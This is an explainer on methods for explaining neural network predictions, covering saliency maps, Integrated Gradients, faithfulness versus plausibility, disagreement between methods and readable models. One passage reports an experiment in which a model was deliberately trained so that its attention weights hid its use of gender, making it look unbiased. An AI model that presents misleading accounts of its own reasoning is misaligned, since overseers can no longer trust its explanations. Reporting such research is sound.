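# Methods for explaining neural network predictions in vision and language models

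## What it means to explain a prediction

An explanation of a neural network's prediction is anything someone offers as an account of why the network made it. It may be a heatmap over a photograph, a list of scored words, a synthetic image or an English sentence. Producing one takes special methods because nobody writes a network's rules by hand. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the data. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the resulting strategies as inscrutable to the developers of the company's Claude models.

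High accuracy on test data does not show that those strategies are sound. In the *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar describes a model for detecting whales in sound recordings that had learned to rely on artefacts in the audio files. This did not lower its test score. Finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons people want explanations.

The field is called both explainability (or "explainable AI", XAI) and interpretability, and there is no agreed difference between the two terms. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST ties explainability to how a system reached a decision, and interpretability to why it did so and what the output means to the user. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) instead call a model interpretable if people can follow it from its structure, and explainable if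 it comes with explicit descriptions such as rules. They then use the words interchangeably, as do most writers, including Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review of work on models that combine several kinds of input. "Mechanistic interpretability" is a newer and somewhat narrower label. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, the researcher Chris Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits (small groups of internal components that reproduce a model's behaviour on a narrow task) from heatmap methods, which were meeting growing scepticism at the time.

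### Image classifiers and language models as functions

An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores. For a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side, the input is 150,528 numbers and the output is one raw score, called a logit, for each class. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes. A class's probability can therefore rise only because another class's logit fell, which is why many explanation methods work on the logit instead.

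A language model also maps its input to logits. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the output is one logit for each token in the vocabulary that could come next. A sentiment model may have just two logits, "positive" and "negative". A user can also ask a general language model whether a review is favourable and compare the logits of the two possible answers.

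Many methods use the gradient of a logit with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per input number, which gives the rate at which the logit would change if that number alone moved slightly. If the entry for a pixel is 0.3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. Computing the gradient takes little compute, because the software that trains networks finds all the entries in one backward pass. Gradients are local, meaning that an entry describes tiny changes around this photograph and may not predict how the logit changes if the pixel goes black.

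Most models in this field use one of two designs. One is the convolutional network, which slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum at every position, and a simple non-linear step follows, such as setting negative values to zero. The results, called activations, form one grid per filter, and the next layer runs its own filters over those grids. A unit deep in the network depends on a large area of the image, but its position in the grid still roughly matches a position in the image. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and parts of objects.

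A transformer splits text into tokens, or an image into small square patches, and turns each piece into a vector. Each layer then updates all the vectors in two steps. For each position, the attention step computes weights over the positions it can draw on and adds a mixture of their vectors in those proportions. A small network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector through a "skip connection", which also lets information reach later layers without passing through attention. Attention weights can look like a ready-made explanation, but they leave out the information that skip connections carry. Kibria and colleagues found that attention-based techniques were the most common in the studies they reviewed, although skip connections carry a significant share of the information and few researchers had examined them closely.

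### What the methods return

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a bird on a branch and gives its highest logit to "bird", and a sentiment model classifies the review phrase "not bad" as positive. Methods from four families give quite different explanations of these predictions.

An attribution assigns a score to each part of the input, or to each internal component, for how much it contributed to one output. For the photograph, each pixel or patch gets a score. A heatmap of these scores is called a saliency map, and it might be bright over the head and wing and dim over the leaves. For the phrase, "not" and "bad" each get a score.

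Those two numbers can be defined in more than one way. In an invented example, the positive logit minus the negative one is 0 when both words are blank, −0.5 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone, and +1 for "not bad". Deleting "bad" from the full phrase lowers the score by 1.5, so "bad" contributed +1.5. Adding "bad" to the blank input lowers the score by 2, so "bad" contributed −2. Both figures are correct for the same model, so an attribution method has to choose between them or combine them. It also has to choose a baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of a feature (here, the blank).

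In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used the sentence "This movie is not bad" to show how word scores mislead. Scores that fitted the model well for that sentence gave "not" a positive weight. A reader who assumed the same weight in a sentence containing "not good" would have expected the opposite of the model's actual behaviour.

Their alternative is close to an extractive rationale, a passage selected from the input as the reason for the prediction. It consists of the words "not" and "bad" together, with no scores. The claim is that if both words are kept and the others are replaced with similar ones, the model will still predict "positive" in at least 95% of cases. For the photograph, the explanation would be a cut-out of the bird. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with a beagle, keeping parts of the dog fixed and covering everything else with other pictures. The classifier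 still predicted "beagle" with high confidence even when the new background put the dog under water, which few people would have guessed from the label alone.

A free-text rationale is new text written to explain a prediction. For the photograph, it might be "It has feathers and a beak, and it is perching", and for the phrase, "the reviewer is giving mild praise". A rationale can mention things that a heatmap cannot express, such as mildness, but nothing about its form ensures that it reflects the model's computation.

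Feature visualisation shows what a unit inside the network responds to, either by synthesising an input that activates the unit or by collecting real inputs that do. For a unit with a high activation on the bird photograph, the synthesised image might be full of repeated feather patterns, while the collected images might be photographs of plumage. For a unit in the sentiment model, the collected text might include "not terrible" and "hardly a failure", which would suggest that the unit responds to negated criticism.

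### One prediction or the whole model

Attributions and rationales usually explain a single prediction, and such explanations are called "local". A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a range of inputs. The two are nearly the same in a linear model, because each feature has the same weight for every input, but they differ in a neural network. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that the wheelhouse was the important region in some photographs of ships, and the sails or the bow in others. When they averaged the heatmaps, they could see only that ships tend to be in the middle of the picture.

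Clustering heatmaps worked better than averaging them. Clustering one classifier's heatmaps for the class "horse" revealed four patterns. One centred on a horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar scenery. The other two centred on a source tag printed on the photograph, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape ones.

Feature visualisation is closer to a global explanation, because it describes a unit over all inputs. It does not show whether the unit affected the bird prediction. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) stress this difference between what a model encodes and what it uses in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of over 110 methods for language. Researchers have found, for example, that language models encode grammatical tense and number even when these are irrelevant to the task's labels.

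### Post-hoc explanation and models readable by design

All the methods above are post-hoc: they compute an explanation for a model that someone has already trained. The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly. The standard case is linear:

y = a + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

In a linear model, each feature x contributes its value times its coefficient k, and anyone can look up the coefficients. Small decision trees are readable in a similar way. But the simplicity that makes a linear model readable also limits it. With one weight per word, it cannot class "bad" and "not good" as negative while classing "good" and "not bad" as positive, because the fixed weight for "not" would have to lower the score of "good" and raise the score of "bad". The designer can add a feature for each such pair of words, but this approach soon fails for photographs, since a single pixel means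 nothing on its own.

Even when a readable model performs well enough, its readability has limits. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that coefficients are no longer a reliable guide when input features are correlated. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar says that only very short trees and very sparse regressions might count as "entirely interpretable", and that the border between the two approaches is blurred. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) go further in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, which several papers had presented as inherently interpretable before others questioned that claim.

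### Faithfulness and plausibility

The same paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and most of the later argument depends on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many authors conflated the two, and that most did not say which one they were after. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. This may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will rely on it.

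An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, most obviously when it is written after the prediction. If a second network learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones, it is trained to sound right, and nothing guarantees that its explanations reflect the first network's computation. In a 2020 experiment recounted by Lyu and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while it still used gender to make its predictions. The attention weights were a plausible but unfaithful explanation, since they made the model look unbiased.

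An explanation can seem implausible and still describe the model correctly. The best-known example involves an older, non-neural classifier that did well on a standard collection of 9,963 images. For some horse pictures, the heatmap was brightest over a source tag in the lower left corner, which has nothing to do with horses. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply. They then pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmap looked implausible because the classifier was using the tag to identify horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

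Most of the evidence here comes from the cutting and pasting. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, with the watermark on half of each, and with no watermark. The watermark helped to predict the class only in the first condition, and the networks trained that way did use it, since their accuracy dropped once it stopped being informative. But all five attribution methods tested marked the watermark as important under all three conditions, even in networks trained without it. Whether the watermark was informative explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance it received. One of the five methods had been used in the horse study, with the same settings.

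A heatmap that is bright over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. In one comparison from the horse study, however, the heatmaps did track a real difference between two models. For a neural network trained on the same collection, the heatmap was brightest over the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed the network's output.

Lyu and colleagues point out that an explanation can look odd either because the model works in an odd way or because the explanation misrepresents the model, and examining the explanation more closely will not show which. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test faithfulness by intervening on the input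 or the model, and use human annotations and user studies only to assess plausibility and usefulness.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show what the model had used.

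A perfectly faithful explanation would have to include the model's full computation, such as a printout of every weight, and nobody could read it. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep producing such counterexamples. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice for a given model and task, or even for a single input.

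## Deciding what the explanation is for and choosing a method

An explanation has to be faithful enough for a particular use, so the first step is to write down who will read it, which decision it should change, and what finding would show it to be wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which showed the type of x-ray machine. An engineer who suspects this must decide whether to retrain the network with the word masked. If a heatmap is bright over the word, the engineer can cover the word and run the network again. If the pneumonia logit barely changes, the suspicion was probably wrong.

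A radiologist using the same network must instead decide whether to overrule it for one patient. Even an accurate heatmap may not help with that decision. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a heatmap that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step.

A scientist may want to learn about the disease itself. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation of a reliable model shows what the model relies on. That can support a hypothesis, but it does not show that the disease works the same way. Evidence for or against the hypothesis has to come from outside the model.

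Access to the network and available compute narrow the choice further. Gradient methods need the network's internals, while methods that hide parts of the input need only its outputs. A plain gradient takes one backward pass. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at steps between a baseline and the input, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) used 400 steps per photograph. Exact Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features, require 2ⁿ combinations for n features, or 128 for a table with seven columns and over a million for one with twenty. For a twenty-column table, the same paper sampled 3,000 combinations instead.

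| Choice | What suits it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging: does the model use a shortcut? | Attributions on suspect cases, then cutting out or pasting in the feature | A bright heatmap alone is weak evidence |
| Auditing: does the model go wrong across a group of cases? | Clustered attributions, or a readable model in place of the network | Averages hide rare patterns |
| Decision support: should the user accept this output? | A readable model if one performs as well; otherwise an attribution or extractive rationale | A convincing explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer |
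| Scientific study: what pattern has the model found? | Attributions over many inputs, feature visualisation, circuits | The pattern may hold only in the model |
| Access to weights | Gradient attributions, synthesised feature visualisations, circuits | Often impossible for commercial models |
| Access to outputs only | Attributions that hide parts of the input; rationales | Many queries per attribution; free-text rationales may be merely plausible |
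| One prediction | Attribution or rationale | May not hold for the next input |
| Many predictions | Clustered attributions, feature visualisation, readable models | A unit can respond to something without affecting the output |
| Small compute budget | Plain gradient | Describes only tiny changes to the input |
| Large compute budget | Integrated Gradients, sampled Shapley values | Results depend on the baseline and the number of steps or samples |

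### How people choose now

Few explainability projects seem to start by stating what the explanation is for. Moshkovitz and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% ran a study with human users.

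These figures are based on what papers claim, so a weak faithfulness test counts as much as a strong one. They are also approximate. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors at that rate could shift each figure but are unlikely to close the gap between 77% and 11%.

The same team surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, most of them academics. Feature attribution was the most common choice, used by 70.6%, although only 18% of the conference papers were mainly about it. Asked why they chose their method, 52.9% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% that it was popular, and 29.4% that rigorous research backed it. Although 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, 76.5% said the method had helped moderately or significantly.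 Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. They also cite earlier research that found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

They conclude that the field should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. They do not ask for a pause, and their criticism is not aimed at research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. They also answer three objections:

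- Existing methods may be too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers should discard them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods, and need not rescue the old ones.
- Quick methods can help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They reply that theory can prevent years of work on dead ends.
- Deep learning worked before anyone had a theory of it, and explanation might follow the same path. They reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy rising on shared benchmarks, whereas explanation research has no clear signal of progress.

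The reply about benchmarks is the strongest, and the history of the field supports it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a similar history for saliency maps and attention. Researchers introduced the methods with simple demonstrations, later experiments cast doubt on them, and further tests gave conflicting results. The reply about dead ends is weaker, because many respondents got some help from methods they had chosen for convenience. Once a team has named a decision, it can also measure whether the explanation improves that decision, without waiting for the whole field to agree on a benchmark.

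### When methods disagree

People who run several methods on one prediction often get conflicting explanations. Of 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreement. Nearly all thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so differences in scores did not bother them. They did object when methods disagreed about the top features, their order, or their signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

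Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these complaints. Four of them compare the k features with the largest absolute scores. In an invented example with k = 4, method A's top four words in a film review are, in order, "superb" (+), "thin" (−), "but" (+) and "acting" (+). Method B's are "superb" (+), "thin" (+), "acting" (+) and "plot" (−).

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists. Here it is 3/4.
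- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, "superb" and "thin", which gives 2/4.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign, "superb" and "acting", which also gives 2/4.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. Only "superb" qualifies, so it is 1/4.

The other two measures compare how two methods order any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

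The team compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. Four use gradients. The other two are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. For news text, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, but 0.001 between two methods that scored single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image).

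Some of these measures can mislead. With seven features and k = 5, as in the defendant data, two methods choosing at random would share 71% of their top features on average, so high feature agreement there means little. Rank agreement can instead understate similarity. If one method puts an extra word first and otherwise matches the other, every shared word moves down one place and rank agreement is 0, even though the two lists share 10 of their 11 words.

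Two methods can also give different scores because they measure different things, as with the two correct scores for "bad" in "not bad". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that most reported disagreement arises this way. It suggests first checking that both methods explain the same output score and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and definitions of an absent feature, and then measuring each method's approximation error with a larger run. A conflict is a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

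In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Of the 14 participants who had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% suggested a measure such as fidelity to the model.

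*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This may spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### The case for readable models

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would avoid these problems by using a readable model instead of explaining a black box (a model too complicated or secret for people to follow). She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the original model itself, so any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation is wrong for a tenth of cases and the user cannot tell which, the user cannot trust it for any case.

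An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so a linear approximation may depend on race even if COMPAS does not. Heatmaps often give too little detail. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

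Her alternative works only if readable models are accurate enough, and she calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. One of her examples has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The algorithm that found these rules minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

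With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. On data from Florida, the resulting model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin argues that limited data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a readable one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) builds on this argument and recommends readable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions. Rudin also proposes a legal rule against deploying a black box for some of these decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

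Most of her evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns. For photographs, she points to a network that compares parts of a bird with stored parts of training images, such as a sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities. It was roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, reports mixed evidence on the trade-off. In one study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, readable models were somewhat less accurate. Another, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off but also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

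The main reply to Rudin is that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) compares explanations to scientific models, which leave out or distort details and still help people understand and predict. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) likewise notes that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. An explanation can also be incomplete without being false. For example, the rule Ribeiro and colleagues give for "not bad" leaves out nearly everything about the model and may still be true.

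*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) says that simplified explanations give real insight, provided that users know where and how they depart from the model. In the survey, 44.1% of users could not check an explanation's quality, which suggests that many do not know this. Rudin's argument therefore means that anyone relying on a post-hoc explanation needs to test it, but it does not rule such explanations out.

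Sometimes there is also no readable model to switch to. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that existing or inaccessible systems can be explained only post hoc, and that engineers also use post-hoc tools for debugging. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models where feasible but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for large language models. A team making a high-stakes decision from tabular data should therefore try a readable model first, while a team working with a language model will usually have to explain it post hoc and test the explanation.

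### What to fix and report before computing anything

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for additive attributions and illustrate it by filling it in for Integrated Gradients on an image classifier. Most additive attributions take the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, and divide it among the features.

| Item | What to report | Illustrative entry |
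|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output score | ResNet-50, a convolutional network; logit of the predicted class |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | Single pixels |
| 3 | The baseline | The same photograph, heavily blurred |
| 4 | What an absent feature means | The pixel takes its value from the blurred photograph |
| 5 | The path or sampling scheme | A straight line from baseline to photograph, in 200 steps |
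| 6 | Mathematical guarantees the method has and lacks | Scores add up to the difference in logits, among others |
| 7 | Approximation error, samples and random seeds | Error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8 | A randomisation test: does the heatmap change when the weights are random? | Pass |
| 9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | 0.74 on a test that adds pixels in ranked order; 0.18 for sensitivity to small input changes |
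| 10 | Known failure modes that may apply | Near-zero gradients at inactive units; unnatural images along the path |

A team can settle the first five items, choose the tests for items 8 and 9, and decide what counts as a pass in advance. Otherwise someone may try several baselines and keep the heatmap that looks most sensible, which again selects for plausibility. The checklist has no entry for the reader, the decision or the finding that would show the explanation wrong, so the team has to add these. For the chest x-ray network, the team might write that the engineer will retrain it if covering the word "portable" changes the diagnosis in more than 2% of new images.

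## Computing attributions from gradients

Gradient methods began with an analogy to linear models. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but very close to a particular photograph x₀ it behaves almost like a linear model:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these gradient entries as the weights. Each colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, so they took the largest absolute value and drew the results as a saliency map. They expected pixels with large values to lie on the object, since those pixels need the smallest change to move the score. The maps matched this expectation to some extent. In a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects, all five guesses based on the maps were wrong for 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winner.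 Unlike the winner's network, theirs had learned from image labels alone, without boxes.

### From rates to contributions

A gradient entry is only a rate of change, whereas a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times its value. Gradient times input applies the same product to a network:

score for feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input scores add up to the output for a linear model with no constant term, but they may not for a network. For example, f = x₁x₂ has an output of 6 at the input (2, 3). The gradient there is (3, 2), so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to 12. The total is too large because each input gets full credit for the product, even though the product depends on both.

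Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying by the input also makes the maps sharper, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white pixels can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there. A pixel with the value 0 also gets a score of 0 whatever its gradient. If 0 stands for black, the map cannot highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

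### Why gradient maps look noisy

Plain gradient maps are speckled, with bright pixels in the background as well as on the object. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually added noise to a photograph, stopping while the result still looked identical to the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel changed a great deal.

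For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its gradient, 1 + cos(1000x), swings between 0 and 2. The gradient at a single point is therefore an unreliable estimate of the overall slope, which is 1.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides remedies for noisy gradients into those that change the backward pass and those that add noise to cancel noise. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), belongs to the first group. It changes how the gradient passes through a ReLU, the non-linear function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The ordinary gradient passes through wherever the ReLU's input was positive, but guided backpropagation also requires the arriving gradient to be positive.

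| Input to the ReLU | Gradient arriving from the layer above | Ordinary gradient passed down | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting pictures are much cleaner, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they no longer show a true gradient. Discarding negative values at every layer removes evidence against the class, and the maps depend very little on which class they are meant to explain. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that the dog and cat maps for a photograph of both animals were nearly identical. They also showed people such maps for images with two kinds of object and asked which one each map depicted. The answers were right 44% of the time, no better than guessing.

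*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation recovers the input image and does not reflect the network's decision. The method also fails randomisation tests, so the sharpness of its attribution maps is not a reason to trust them.

SmoothGrad leaves the backward pass alone and averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the photograph:

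SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εⱼ), where each εⱼ is random Gaussian noise

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the standard deviation of the noise was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In the one-variable example, 50 copies with a standard deviation of 0.1 usually give an average gradient between 0.8 and 1.2, close to the overall slope. Using 50 copies takes 50 backward passes instead of one.

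The evidence that smoothing helps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found the smoothed maps more coherent, but this only concerns how plausible the maps look. They accept that the scattered pixels might matter to the network, in which case smoothing would hide their importance. Sarpong and Commey point out that the averaged gradient is the gradient of a different function, the network's mean output over noisy copies of the image. Many implementations average the gradients' absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

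The noise SmoothGrad adds also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example to values brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid inputs introduce more noise. It measures this noise by the probability that a sample falls out of range, which it puts at about 12.6% for almost every SmoothGrad map.

The way scores are converted to colours affects the impression a map gives. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer for varied photographs, because gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. They also capped scores at the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

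### Integrated Gradients and its axioms

Smoothing over a small neighbourhood does not help when the function is flat there. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both assign x an attribution of 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, once a photograph contains plenty of evidence for "bird", a slight change to the wing may barely change a classifier's score.

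Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this with Integrated Gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

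For f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores add up to the output, 6.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. Three of the axioms do most of the work:

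- Sensitivity. If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. This rules out the plain gradient and gradient times input, as the flat function shows, and also guided backpropagation. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.
- Implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. This rules out some methods that replace the gradient with their own layer-by-layer rules, including relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from the baseline activations.
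- Completeness. The scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′). This rules out gradient times input, which gave 12 for an output of 6.

Implementation invariance is easiest to see in a pair of networks from the same paper:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

A and B have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's standard "Rescale" rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for A but 2 and −1 for B, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant, but this pair is a counterexample.

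Completeness follows from calculus. A small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of each feature's gradient times the distance it moves. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives the total change in output. Completeness also guarantees sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole change.

The argument works for any smooth path from baseline to input, so these axioms do not single out the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues choose it because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averaging over several paths can also meet these requirements, as Shapley values do. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan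 and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) presents other sets of axioms that also lead to integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey reply that each such result assumes a particular class of methods from the start. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that a method can satisfy the axioms without producing a useful explanation. The axioms are therefore more useful for identifying faulty methods than for proving that a method is right.

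### Choosing the baseline

A different baseline can give very different scores. For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of 3 and 3, but the baseline (2, 0) gives 0 and 6. With the second baseline, x₁ already has its final value, so x₂ gets all the credit. Both pairs sum to 6, the change in output, and Sarpong and Commey note of the same function that neither answer is an error.

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Every black pixel then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, so a black ball on a white background would be missing from the attribution map. A white baseline would give credit to the ball but not to the background. The other common baselines have similar problems.

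| Baseline | Reason to use it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | A valid input that contains no object | Black pixels |
| Random noise | Contains no object and favours no colour | Edges may look less clean |
| Blurred photograph | Removes fine detail but keeps the overall colours | Areas that blurring barely changes, such as the middle of a plain object |
| Average training image | Close to typical pixel values | Pixels near the average colour, often grey |
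| Many training images, with the scores averaged | No single colour loses all its credit | The comparison is with typical images, which contain objects of their own |
| All-zero word vectors, for text | Training tends to give unimportant words small vectors | Matches no real text |

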